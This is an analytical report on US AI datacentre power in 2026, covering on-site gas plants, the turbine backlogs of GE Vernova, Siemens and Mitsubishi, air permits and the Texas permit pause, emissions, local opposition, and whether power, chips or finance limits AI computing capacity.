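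How much computing the plant could support depends on whether 2.67 GW is its nameplate capacity or the firm power it can deliver. Holbrook and colleagues round the figure to 2.7 GW and treat it as nameplate capacity, the output of all the machines running together. That would support about 1.6 GW of IT power at Shackelford's ratio. If Chevron has instead promised 2.67 GW of firm power, the plant could support closer to 1.9 GW, but Chevron would have to build a larger one.

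The long contract should also make it easier for Chevron to borrow for the plant. Many other projects have stalled because they lack such a contract. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes one of them, Project Matador in Texas. Its developer, Fermi America, says the project is under construction, but satellite photographs showed no noticeable activity for months, because Fermi couldn't raise the money to build without a tenant.

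### How much is planned and how much is real

By October 2026, developers had announced more than 115 GW of on-site gas plants for US datacentres, according to Cleanview figures in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Of this, 15.8 GW was under construction and 4.9 GW was operating. Other researchers give higher totals, mostly because they define the plants differently.

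| Source | Total | Under construction | Operating | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, October 2026 | over 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW | US plants behind the meter |
| Global Energy Monitor, August 2026 | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | Left out | US plants of 50 MW or more that mainly serve datacentres |
| BloombergNEF, November 2026 | 165 GW in the US, 181 GW worldwide | Not given | Not given | Proposals at every stage, for all kinds of datacentre |

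Global Energy Monitor counts both plants behind the meter and "dedicated" plants, which may be away from the datacentre. In January, Global Energy Monitor (2026) defined on-site generation more narrowly, as power produced at the datacentre independently of the public grid. Some of the near doubling it reported for the first half of the year may therefore come from the wider definition. According to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026), the research company BloombergNEF says its own total shows the potential scale and is not a forecast.

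The amount under construction is also less certain than the 15.8 GW figure suggests. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* counted only 1.1 GW in June. In October, Thomas's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026) reported that construction had roughly quadrupled since then, which would give about 4.4 GW. The 15.8 GW may include plants whose datacentres are under construction but whose generators have not arrived.

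The figure for operating plants is more reliable. SemiAnalysis independently expected on-site plants to power about 3 GW of US IT capacity by the end of 2026. At Shackelford's ratio of engines to IT power, that would take about 4.9 GW of generators, which matches Cleanview's count. If all of those datacentres run AI, they have about 8% of the world's AI capacity. In June, Thomas expected no more than 3.2 GW of generators by the end of the year, so the plants are opening faster than forecast.

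Most of the announced capacity will probably never operate. More than half of the datacentre projects that Global Energy Monitor tracks have not named a manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter have no start date. Thomas estimates in Human Progress' *US Data Centers Are Driving a Surge in Gas-Fired Power Projects* that about 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically reached operation. At that rate, about 35 GW of Cleanview's 115 GW would operate.

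Equipment orders suggest the share could be higher this time. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site AI power, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. However, some buyers have ordered turbines without a site, hoping to find a use for them or resell them.

The need for on-site gas also depends on how fast the grid can connect datacentres. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new datacentre demand in one year. If it can't exceed that rate, datacentres will need 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 to meet the company's main forecast. That is more than the 35 GW above, so developers would have to finish a larger share of their projects than usual, or the grid would have to connect datacentres faster.

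### Temporary plants that may stay

Many developers describe on-site gas as a bridge until the grid connection arrives. At Stargate Abilene, Crusoe installed ten turbines totalling 360 MW so that OpenAI could start work early. The turbines can later serve as backup, which saves the cost of diesel generators. Vantage has run a datacentre in Virginia entirely on eight turbines since September 2025 and plans to connect it to the grid eventually. Meta's campus in El Paso, Texas, will use 813 small gas generators for its first five years, after which the local utility may connect them to its own system.

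Amazon has similar plans on a much larger scale. Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Amazon has bought a site in West Texas with permits for 35 turbines and 7.65 GW, which could become the largest gas plant ever built in the US. Amazon says it designed the campus to switch to grid power when a connection becomes available.

On-site power costs more than grid power when construction is included, but once a plant is built, its owner has a strong financial reason to keep running it. Switching the plant off wouldn't recover most of the construction cost, so the owner only has to compare the grid price with the cost of fuel and maintenance. At the gas price used earlier, fuel for a simple-cycle turbine costs $37 per MWh. Adding $10 for maintenance brings the total to $47, which is much cheaper than buying grid power at $80.

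BloombergNEF's Mark Daly also thinks developers could keep using the plants for economic reasons, according to Refresher's *Hrozba pro klima*. Long contracts are another reason the plants may stay in use. Williams has a ten-year agreement for its plant at Bowling Green, which is within a few hundred feet of a large substation, and Chevron has a twenty-year contract with Microsoft. A campus that gets a grid connection might also use both supplies to run more chips, especially while power is scarce.

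Owners still have reasons to switch to grid power. Hundreds of engines need constant servicing, the grid is usually more reliable, and owners can move trailer-mounted turbines to the next site. A plant kept as a backup would burn very little gas. But owners may instead replace temporary turbines with permanent gas plants. SpaceX plans to power a campus near Brownsville, Texas, with 35 mobile gas turbines at first, then replace them with eight permanent ones.

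### Emissions

BloombergNEF estimates that the on-site plants planned for US datacentres would emit 345 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year by 2035 if all of them were built. Running the same datacentres from the grid, which gets about 40% of its electricity from nuclear and renewable sources, would emit 193 million tonnes. The difference of 152 million tonnes is about a tenth of what the US power industry emitted in 2025. If only 30% of the plants open, the difference falls to about 46 million tonnes, or 3% of the industry's 2025 emissions.

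The Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, gives a much higher figure of 662 million tonnes from 143 GW, according to The Straits Times' *Gas plants for US data centres to fuel climate change*. That is 4.6 million tonnes per gigawatt, about what a simple-cycle turbine would emit if it ran at full power all year. BloombergNEF's figure works out to 2.1 million tonnes per gigawatt, which is more realistic because plants with spare units never need to run them all at once and datacentres rarely draw their full power.

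Gas plants also pollute the air nearby with nitrogen oxides, which aggravate lung disease, and fine particles linked to heart and lung problems (Khaleej Times, *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*, 2026). With good controls, an engine or turbine might emit 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, or about 880 tonnes a year for a gigawatt running nonstop. Oracle's switch from turbines to fuel cells at Project Jupiter would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92%, though the fuel cells would still emit CO2.

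Solar panels and batteries would avoid both problems, but nobody has run a large AI campus on them alone. The nearest example is a small datacentre in Nevada that Crusoe runs with the battery company Redwood Materials. It has 12 MW of solar panels, 63 MWh of used car batteries and a grid connection for backup. Crusoe reported that power was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. At that rate, the datacentre would be without power for about 70 hours a year, compared with six for the average grid customer.

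## Turbine supply, permits and local opposition

A company that builds its own gas plant avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it still needs turbines or engines, a gas supply and an air permit. Most large turbines ordered now will arrive in 2030 or later. Permits can also delay a project. Texas, which leads the country in planned gas plants for datacentres, issued no permits for them for almost two months in autumn 2026.

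### Why turbine output rises slowly

Most of the world's large gas turbines come from GE Vernova in the US, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. The hardest parts to make are the blades just behind the burners, where the gas is hotter than the melting point of the metal. Air flowing through narrow channels inside each blade keeps it from melting. A foundry forms the channels by pouring a nickel alloy around a ceramic core, and often cools the metal so slowly that the blade becomes a single crystal. Few foundries can make these blades, and they also supply jet engine makers.

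Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said in August that supplies of castings and forgings had improved a lot, but he expected several more quarters of "teething pains" (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Turbines already in service need the same parts. GE Vernova has 130 of its largest turbines, the HA type, running and another 195 on order, and each needs a major overhaul every four years. Siemens Energy is expanding its own casting in Florida, but most of those parts will go to existing turbines. Manufacturers also need time to hire and train workers. GE Vernova started doing so about a year before it raised output from 15 GW to 20 GW a year.

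Turbine makers could still expand faster if they were willing to risk another glut. American power companies ordered huge numbers of turbines around 2000, then almost stopped within a few years. AllMind AI, a machine-written summary and so a weak source, attributes the makers' caution to the "painful memory" of that period. Their later losses make this plausible. General Electric, GE Vernova's former parent, wrote off $23 billion after buying the energy business of France's Alstom (The Daily Upside's *GE Vernova Places High-Voltage, $9 Billion Bet on Energy Equipment*). Siemens Energy had written down its aeroderivative turbine business and only reversed those losses in its latest results (RTTNews' *Siemens Energy Q4 Profit, Revenue Rise* (2026)).

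Turbine makers now protect themselves by collecting payment early. The Japanese investment group SoftBank has ordered just under 8 GW of equipment from GE Vernova for one site in Ohio and has already paid more than half the price, although large shipments won't start until 2028. In November SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge after revising its equipment plans for several projects, including this one, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards*. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, says the project is going ahead. If it didn't, GE Vernova would have the deposit and could probably sell the turbines to someone else.

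### Backlogs, delivery dates and prices

The table gives each maker's own figures. Mitsubishi's figure covers only contracts for large turbines. The others include slot reservations, which are payments to hold a place in the queue before a firm order.

| Maker | Under contract | Current output | Expansion plan | Delivery of new orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | at least 130 GW expected by the end of 2026 | about 20 GW a year | 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW by 2030 | 2030 to 2032 |
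| Siemens Energy | 95 GW in June 2026, of which 69 GW were firm orders | 15–16 GW a year | from about 35 large turbines in 2026 to more than 50 in 2028 | three years or more |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW in June 2026 (80 turbines) | Not given | double the 2024 level by 2030 | 2030 or 2031 |

GE Vernova's queue is still growing, and stood at 116 GW in July (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). On 3 December Strazik forecast that it would reach at least 150 GW by the end of 2027, which would mean the company was effectively sold out through 2032 (MarketBeat, *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*). That forecast fits the company's expansion plan, since it will ship 141 GW from 2028 to 2032 if output is 24 GW in 2028, 27 GW in 2029 and 30 GW in each of the next three years.

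GE Vernova's plan could slip because new factory machines take six to 12 months to reach their intended output. About 80% of the machines the company thinks it needs will be in place by the end of 2027. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, hasn't ruled out going above 30 GW.

*Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) is the source for Siemens Energy's delivery time. The company had told S&P Global a few months earlier that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. In August, Bruch still saw no reason to expand beyond the existing plan. Mitsubishi is first increasing output at its current factory, partly by building five to ten turbines of the same model in a row instead of switching models with every order.

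Turbine prices are rising, but not by enough to deter AI companies, for whom late delivery is a much bigger problem. Strazik says new contracts cost 10% to 20% more than at the end of 2025, and the head of Mitsubishi's American business told Nikkei in September that its prices had risen about 20% in a year. Even a 20% rise in the cost of an entire combined-cycle plant would add only $0.4 billion per gigawatt, less than 1% of the price of Foxconn's campus.

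A fall in AI demand would shorten the queue for gas turbines, but probably not end it. Martos reports in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* that plants intended to supply datacentres directly make up 16.9 GW of the 52 GW of gas power under construction in the US. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, calls conventional power the company's main source of growth. Utilities and independent power producers placed 94% of Mitsubishi's turbine orders in 2024 and 2025, although some of these buyers will serve datacentres through the grid.

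Mitsubishi's chief executive, Eisaku Ito, expects the cost of off-grid power to push datacentres back to utilities (Penrod, 2026, *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities*). Ito has an interest in saying so, because utilities are Mitsubishi's main customers. But on-site power costs nearly twice as much as grid power, so his prediction is reasonable wherever the grid can connect new sites quickly.

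### Getting round the queue

Large turbines also take a long time to install. GE Vernova allows about 18 months for on-site work after shipment, so a turbine shipped in 2030 or 2031 would start producing power in 2032 or 2033. An aeroderivative turbine can be running in about six months. Patel describes some customers who therefore buy aeroderivatives for the first part of a project and wait for large turbines to supply the rest.

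Others put small industrial turbines on trailers. Siemens Energy is supplying 119 turbines of about 14 MW each to Dynamis Power Solutions, which will build them into mobile units with a total capacity of more than 1.7 GW (Business Wire's *Dynamis Power Solutions and Siemens Energy Support Growing U.S. Power Demand* (2026)). Siemens Energy has also raised its production capacity for mid-sized turbines from about 50 a year to 80, and plans to reach 100 in 2028.

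The wait for small turbines may be getting longer too. Kawasaki Heavy Industries, another Japanese maker, told Nikkei that its small and mid-sized turbines were booked about five years ahead. But Bruch expects more companies to enter this part of the market, and the Italian maker Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US. Piston engines are the easiest way around the shortage, because they don't need large single-crystal blades and more companies make them.

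### Gas supply

One Texas campus has contracted for about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day per gigawatt of engines. At that rate, if 35 GW of the planned on-site plants open and run at 70% of capacity on average, they will burn about 4.9 billion cubic feet a day. The US now uses roughly 90 billion cubic feet a day, so it can supply the plants, but prices may rise. About 60% of American households use gas for heating and cooking and could pay more, Matthias Fripp of the research group Energy Innovation points out, according to Newsroom America.

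Getting the gas to a particular site can be harder. A pipeline that crosses a state border needs approval from FERC, the federal energy regulator, and can take several years, while one that stays inside Texas doesn't. Gas is also cheap in West Texas, where producers have at times paid buyers to take it because the pipelines were full. New pipelines out of the region should make such low prices less common.

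A campus with no grid connection needs a firm gas transport contract, which gives it priority when a pipeline is full. The contract doesn't help if the gas stops flowing. In February 2021, wells and pipeline equipment across Texas froze when demand for heating was highest.

### What an air permit requires

A developer needs an air permit under the federal Clean Air Act before building a power plant. State and local agencies issue these permits, and how strictly they review a plant depends on how much it could emit in a year. The strictest review generally applies above 100 US tons of a pollutant for a combined-cycle plant and above 250 tons for a plant made up of simple-cycle turbines or engines. These thresholds are lower in places where the air already fails federal standards. With good controls, about 260 MW running all year would emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides, so a gigawatt plant would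 far exceed both thresholds.

The developer then has to show that the plant will use the best available pollution controls. One common control is a catalyst that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The developer also has to model how the emissions will spread to show that they won't push local air pollution over federal limits. The agency publishes a draft permit and takes public comments for at least 30 days.

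By law, the agency has a year to decide once the application is complete, and preparing the application can take months. Smaller plants go through a simpler and faster process, as do some larger plants whose owners accept a legal cap on emissions, for example by agreeing to run them only as backup. Such a cap is little use to a campus that needs its plant all day.

Developers often start building a datacentre before they have the permit for its power plant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) encouraged this in September 2025, when it said companies could begin building the parts of a site that don't emit pollution. Starting early can save many months, but a developer may end up with a finished building and no legal way to power it.

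### Turbines without permits in Memphis

xAI, now SpaceXAI, took a bigger gamble at Colossus 1. It opened the site in 2024, before the grid could supply enough power, and ran it on trailer-mounted gas turbines without an air permit. The Shelby County Health Department, which handles permits in Memphis, took the view that mobile turbines didn't need one if they stayed in one place for less than 364 days.

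In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group working with local residents, published aerial photographs of 35 turbines at the site, with a total capacity of about 420 MW. Thermal images suggested that almost all of them were running, although the mayor had said that only 15 were. Many of the nearest residents live in Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood with a long history of industrial pollution.

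The civil rights group NAACP gave notice in June 2025 that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act. In July the county issued a permit for 15 turbines totalling 247 MW, and local groups appealed against it. xAI said the permitted turbines would have modern pollution controls, and its supporters pointed to the taxes and jobs the site would bring.

In January 2026 the EPA rejected the county's reading of the law, saying in a new rule on turbine emissions that turbines like these need permits even if they are portable or temporary. By then xAI had used the same approach for Colossus 2, with turbines just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where the state regulator had also treated the mobile turbines as exempt. The regulator approved 41 permanent turbines there in March 2026, and the NAACP sued over the unpermitted ones in April.

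Legal battles over the turbines continued in November 2026, according to Newsroom America. By then, xAI had been using the computing power for about two years. An idle gigawatt campus costs about $700 million a month, so a fine would have to be very large to outweigh the benefit of that use. A court order to switch the turbines off would be a much stronger deterrent.

### The Texas pause

In September 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the Texas environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for datacentre projects, including their gas plants. An audit he had ordered was already holding up new grid connections. Developers in Texas therefore had trouble getting new power from either the grid or their own gas plants.

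Six weeks later Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who has promised a longer pause, lasting until the state has stricter rules for datacentres. Abbott stays in office until 19 January, and in November the regulator began approving permits again. Within a few days it had approved 2.9 GW of gas plants, according to Cleanview, which checks the state's permit database daily.

One of these permits covers SpaceX's mobile turbines near Brownsville, which total about 750 MW. Satellite photographs showed that SpaceX began installing them before it had the permit.

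Cleanview found another 38 applications pending and expects Texas to approve 6 to 10 GW more before Hinojosa takes over. The 16 December vote on Chevron's plant for Microsoft also falls within Abbott's term, and the decision on VoltaGrid's second permit in Shackelford County may too. Without that permit, OpenAI's campus there would have less than half the power it needs.

A longer pause on new permits would have a limited effect at first. Texas has issued permits for 24 GW of on-site gas plants, equal to more than a quarter of the gas power operating in the state, but only about 3 GW is running or under construction. The other 21 GW is waiting for a developer or a customer to go ahead. A pause wouldn't cancel those permits, though they normally lapse if construction doesn't start within 18 months, unless the holder gets an extension.

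It is also unclear how firmly Hinojosa could impose a pause. The three commissioners who run the environmental regulator serve staggered six-year terms, so Hinojosa will start with Abbott's appointees. They may be slower to stop permits for a new governor than they were for Abbott.

### Anthropic's Nexus campus

An existing permit doesn't help a project if it is the wrong kind. Nexus Data Centers is building a campus about an hour south of Dallas for Anthropic, which has signed four leases there. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that Google, which has supported other Anthropic sites, had guaranteed Anthropic's lease and power payments in return for about 20% of the project. The guarantee helped Nexus get a $15 billion loan led by Morgan Stanley.

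The campus is supposed to have a 1.6 GW gas plant. Construction is well under way, though so far Nexus has an air permit only for 24 engines with a capacity of about 490 MW, less than a third of the planned total. It has applied for a second permit to install up to 5.2 GW of GE turbines, but Cleanview sees no way for the state to issue it before Abbott leaves office.

Nexus has told regulators that the plant will have no physical connection to any utility, so Anthropic can't use the grid as a backup. Adding a connection would mean joining the stalled Texas queue for grid connections. At Shackelford's ratio of engines to IT power, 490 MW of engines would support about 300 MW of IT power, compared with nearly 1 GW for the full plant.

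The delay could be expensive, because interest on $15 billion would be about $1.2 billion a year at 7.75%, the rate on the debt for Anthropic's Lake Mariner site. If Google's guarantee starts only when each building is ready, as at Lake Mariner, the developer and its lenders would bear the cost of a late permit first. Anthropic would mainly lose time, but it would lose more if it had already leased the chips and couldn't run them elsewhere.

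Nexus may still get the permit. Hinojosa has promised stricter conditions rather than a permanent ban, and Nexus could open the first buildings using the engines it is allowed to run. But a lender that backs a fully off-grid campus before it has its permits takes a political risk that has little to do with demand for AI.

### Local opposition

Local governments can stop a project much earlier by refusing to rezone the land. Data Center Watch, a research project of the security firm 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of US datacentre projects in the second quarter of 2025. Its estimate for roughly the previous ten months was $64 billion, with $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. The climate news site Heatmap counted 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Together, those 25 projects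 would have needed at least 4.7 GW of power.

These counts are a poor measure of lost computing power. A delayed project may open a few months late, and a developer may blame opposition for dropping a site that had no tenant anyway. Companies also propose more sites than they expect to build, so a campus cancelled in one county may be built in another.

In August 2025, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large datacentre campus. Annexation would have given the site access to city water. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, then went ahead outside the city limits with a cooling system that uses much less water. Whether Project Blue counts as blocked therefore depends on whether a tracker is based on council votes or construction.

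Residents object to noise, water use, the loss of farmland and higher electricity bills, and to air pollution where datacentres have on-site gas plants. Many resent that officials often sign confidentiality agreements and can't say which company is coming. Residents also complain that the jobs don't last. Meta expected Hyperion to employ about 5,000 people at the peak of construction but only about 500 once it was running.

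Developers reply that datacentres pay a lot of tax and need few public services. This is their best argument where the state or county hasn't waived most of the tax to attract them. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the largest cluster of datacentres in the world, gets more than a third of its general revenue from them. Developers also say that newer cooling systems use little water, and many have promised to pay for their own grid upgrades, but neither measure reduces the noise or exhaust from hundreds of engines.

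After the November elections, Bruch, of the supplier Siemens Energy, said that the debate in the US was normal for infrastructure and that he saw no major threat to datacentres there. But he shared some of the residents' concerns, questioning whether some installations were a sensible way to generate power if they caused noise and pollution, according to dpa's *Extremer Gewinnsprung bei Siemens Energy*.

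Some places have stopped accepting new datacentres, at least temporarily. St. Charles, Missouri, passed a one-year moratorium in August 2025, one of the first in the country. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national one. By October 2026, building freezes were common enough that dpa-AFX's report on the turbine maker GE Vernova's results, *GE Vernova wächst weiter rasant*, mentioned them.

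A moratorium usually blocks new applications but lets approved projects proceed, so even a strict one would have little effect on computing supply for the first year or two. It would also make approved sites more valuable, which would favour companies that secured land and permits early.

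## Which constraint binds: power, chips, buildings or money

A late turbine or a building freeze slows AI only if power is the scarcest input. If chips are scarcer, a campus that opens six months late may slow the industry only slightly, because other sites can use its chips in the meantime. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, thinks the main uncertainty is now which constraint limits how much of the planned demand becomes real use. He lists chips, sites, grid connections, economics and politics among the candidates.

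### How to tell which input is scarce

A datacentre needs power, chips and buildings in roughly fixed proportions, so a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another. A company's power, chips and buildings can each support a certain amount of computing, and its money can pay for a certain amount. The company can run only the smallest of these four amounts, and whichever input sets that limit is the binding constraint.

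The table shows an invented company at the start and end of a year.

| Input | Enough in January for | Enough in December for |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1,000 MW | 1,100 MW |
| Chips | 700 MW | 1,500 MW |
| Buildings | 900 MW | 1,200 MW |
| Money | 1,200 MW | 1,600 MW |
| Running capacity | 700 MW | 1,100 MW |

In January, chips for another 100 MW would add 100 MW of running capacity, while another 100 MW of power would add none. By December, another 100 MW of power would add 100 MW of running capacity, but more chips would add none because chips for 400 MW are already sitting in a warehouse. Power has become the constraint, even though the company has more of it than in January, because chip deliveries grew faster. Fixing one shortage helps only until the next constraint binds. Even with unlimited chips in January, the company could run no more than 900 MW because its buildings would be full.

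Companies rarely publish these numbers, so outsiders rely on indirect signs. Chips in storage suggest a lack of powered buildings, while a lack of chips would explain halls that have power but stand empty. A price far above production cost, or a large premium for faster delivery, suggests that an input is scarce. Smuggled servers with eight Nvidia B300 chips sell for about $3 million in China, where US export rules ban direct sales of Nvidia's best chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026). Similar servers cost $770,000 to $1.2 million in the US. Chips are clearly a binding constraint for those Chinese buyers, though not necessarily for buyers elsewhere.

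Growth rates are a less reliable sign of which constraint binds, because an input that grows slowly may still be plentiful if there was a lot to spare at the start. A Stanford course page labels energy the current bottleneck on usable computing because energy is growing by 15% a year, compared with 45% for chip production.

Money differs from the other three inputs because companies use it to buy them. Money is the constraint when a company has a profitable use for more computing, and the power, chips and buildings are available, but it can't raise the funds. A shortage of memory chips makes every campus more expensive, but that alone doesn't make money the constraint.

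### The case that power binds

The best-known evidence for a power shortage comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said on a podcast in late 2025 that the company was short of powered buildings rather than chips, and could end up with chips in storage. Idle chips are strong evidence that something other than chip supply is the constraint, but they don't show whether Microsoft was waiting for electricity or for construction. Other companies, meanwhile, were short of chips.

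*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, called electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing, though as a premise rather than a finding. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, from Works in Progress, agrees that electricity is the main bottleneck but says the country has enough energy and struggles to connect so many new sites to the grid.

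Forecasts suggest generation could also run short. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, expects to have too little power to meet demand in summer 2028, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. PJM has failed to buy as much future capacity as it wanted in two consecutive auctions. These forecasts count many datacentres that may never open, so they probably overstate the shortfall.

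Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, agree that the grid can't add capacity fast enough, but they expect datacentres to get round this limit. They forecast that on-site plants will power more than half of new US datacentre capacity each year by 2028.

### Why Epoch AI thinks power is a smaller problem

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that power would probably be the first constraint on the largest training runs, followed by chip manufacturing. But in December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in a newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

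Ostrovsky makes the same case in a later guide. Electricity costs so little compared with chips that a company buying chips can probably also afford fast but expensive power, such as on-site gas. US generation hasn't grown for decades, but neither has demand, and inflation-adjusted electricity prices have been roughly flat since the early 2000s. Ostrovsky therefore expects supply to grow once demand does.

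Flat electricity prices show that the US hasn't had a serious shortage in the past, but they are weak evidence of how fast it can build now. On Ostrovsky's figures, American AI datacentres could need 100 GW by 2030, compared with the 120 GW that all of US industry used on average in 2025, and US electricity demand hasn't grown that fast since the 1980s.

The main weakness of the cost argument is that paying more brings more power only if someone can supply it. The argument works well for piston engines, fuel cells and batteries, whose makers can expand within a year or two. It works less well for large turbines, which are mostly sold out until 2030, and hardly at all for grid studies or air permits, because a developer can't outbid others for those.

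Events in 2026 have mostly supported Epoch AI's view so far. The world's AI capacity grew from about 30 GW to roughly 50 GW during the year, and on-site gas plants in the US opened faster than Cleanview forecast in June. Datacentres' electricity use rose 17% in 2025 even as bottlenecks tightened, according to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the International Energy Agency's summary of its report.

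The critics are right that power constrains individual sites. Texas stopped approving large grid connections in August, and Anthropic's Nexus campus has permits for less than a third of its planned gas plant. Power has delayed many projects and made others more expensive, but total capacity is still growing very fast.

### The case that chips bind

Buyers had trouble getting chips for much of 2026. The chief executive of Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies, said in June that an order for 1,000 GPUs took 12 to 15 months to arrive, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026). That is about as long as the wait for a piston engine and longer than some on-site power plants have taken to build.

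The shortage starts at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, Broadcom and most of their rivals. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory so that data moves quickly between them. In July, TSMC said packaging capacity was still short, according to *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, StatementDog's transcript and summary of the earnings call.

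TSMC is expanding, but slowly by the standards of AI companies. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* lists three factories for its 3-nanometre process, the one behind Nvidia's Vera Rubin:

- A new factory in Tainan, Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027.
- TSMC's second Arizona factory should follow in the second half of 2027.
- Its second Japanese factory should follow in 2028.

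TSMC is also converting equipment from an older process. Building a factory takes two to three years, and TechSoda expects supply to stay tight for about three years from spring 2026.

In July TSMC raised its 2026 capital spending plan to between $60 billion and $64 billion, above the $53.6 billion analysts had expected, according to S&P Global (2026). It will spend 10% to 20% of that, or $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing and related work. TSMC gave no figure for later years, but said it would spend significantly more over the next three years than over the last three.

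TSMC's prices show little sign of a shortage. According to S&P Global, TSMC's average price per wafer, the silicon disc from which it cuts chips, was lower than analysts expected. Its gross margin rose to 67.7%, but TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) attributes this mainly to lower costs and slightly fuller factories. TSMC seems to ration its capacity among customers rather than sell it to the highest bidder, which leaves chip designers and cloud companies to collect the higher prices.

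Memory prices have risen far more than turbine prices, by about 450% in a year for one common chip compared with 10% to 20% for large turbines. By price alone, memory would be the scarcest input in the buildout, but this comparison exaggerates the difference in scarcity because turbine makers also ration by making buyers wait.

The research firm TrendForce expects server memory prices to keep rising through the second half of 2027, according to Akash Network, which runs a marketplace for rented computing. Akash also cites a report that Nvidia systems shipping from early 2027 will cost about 17% more, adding at least $5 billion to the cost of a gigawatt campus. Since $5 billion is little more than a tenth of Foxconn's cost estimate for the whole site, the increase would reduce the number of campuses companies can afford without stopping them from building.

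The rapid growth in deliveries is the best argument against a hard limit on chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom's deliveries of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, which is more computing power than Colossus 2, the world's largest AI site, has. Part of the increase came from a switch to a more powerful chip, which Broadcom can't repeat every quarter, but the number of chips delivered also rose by about 65%.

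### The case that money binds

Three neocloud executives discussed financing in "Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck", a sponsored article in The Information. The article cites a McKinsey projection that datacentre demand could reach 156 GW by 2030 and puts the investment needed at almost $7 trillion. Charles Fisher, finance chief of the neocloud Lambda, said lenders worry too much that GPUs lose value quickly and that neoclouds have few customers. Lambda's public cloud has more than 10,000 customers, but they provide only about a third of the company's revenue.

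The executives' own remarks don't fully support the headline. Fisher said the difficulty could be "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", because customers want computing long before a new building is ready. Neoclouds also have an interest in persuading lenders that more money is all they need.

Later events are better evidence that some companies are short of money. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), a personal newsletter, reports that CoreWeave's 2031 bonds were yielding about 18% in late November, but banks were still arranging a $4.5 billion loan for the company because a contract with Meta would help repay it. Nscale, another neocloud, said it needed more cash after its debt rose from $137 million to $5.5 billion in three months. Nvidia cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion and made them conditional on the neoclouds finding finance.

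Epoch AI, by contrast, concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term, because investors had committed nearly $50 billion of debt to chips and buildings for Anthropic. It also expected such loans to become cheaper and larger as early deals built up a record of payments.

One lab is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially when its revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Together, Broadcom and Google also support about 91% of the debt. The financing is therefore stronger evidence that investors will lend when a large supplier shares the risk than that they will lend to AI labs in general.

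OpenAI struggled to raise money in its latest funding round even after cutting its target from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited by 聯合新聞網. Money seems to be a binding constraint for weaker borrowers but not yet for the hyperscalers, which still borrow at fairly low rates. If a neocloud can't pay for its chips, a richer company may buy them instead, so one company's shortage of money doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of chips bought.

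### What rental prices show

Rental prices measure how scarce ready-to-use computing is, since a customer who rents a running chip also pays for the power, the building and the finance. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Chips that customers could rent without a contract were sold out. The price of the newer B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks that spring, according to the investor Tunguz, who found that price jumps tended to coincide with the release of new AI models.

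Later in the year, Baseten's suppliers told it to expect a 94% price increase when its B200 contracts came up for renewal in October. By late October, H200 rents had risen 160% since January, Asianet Newsable reports.

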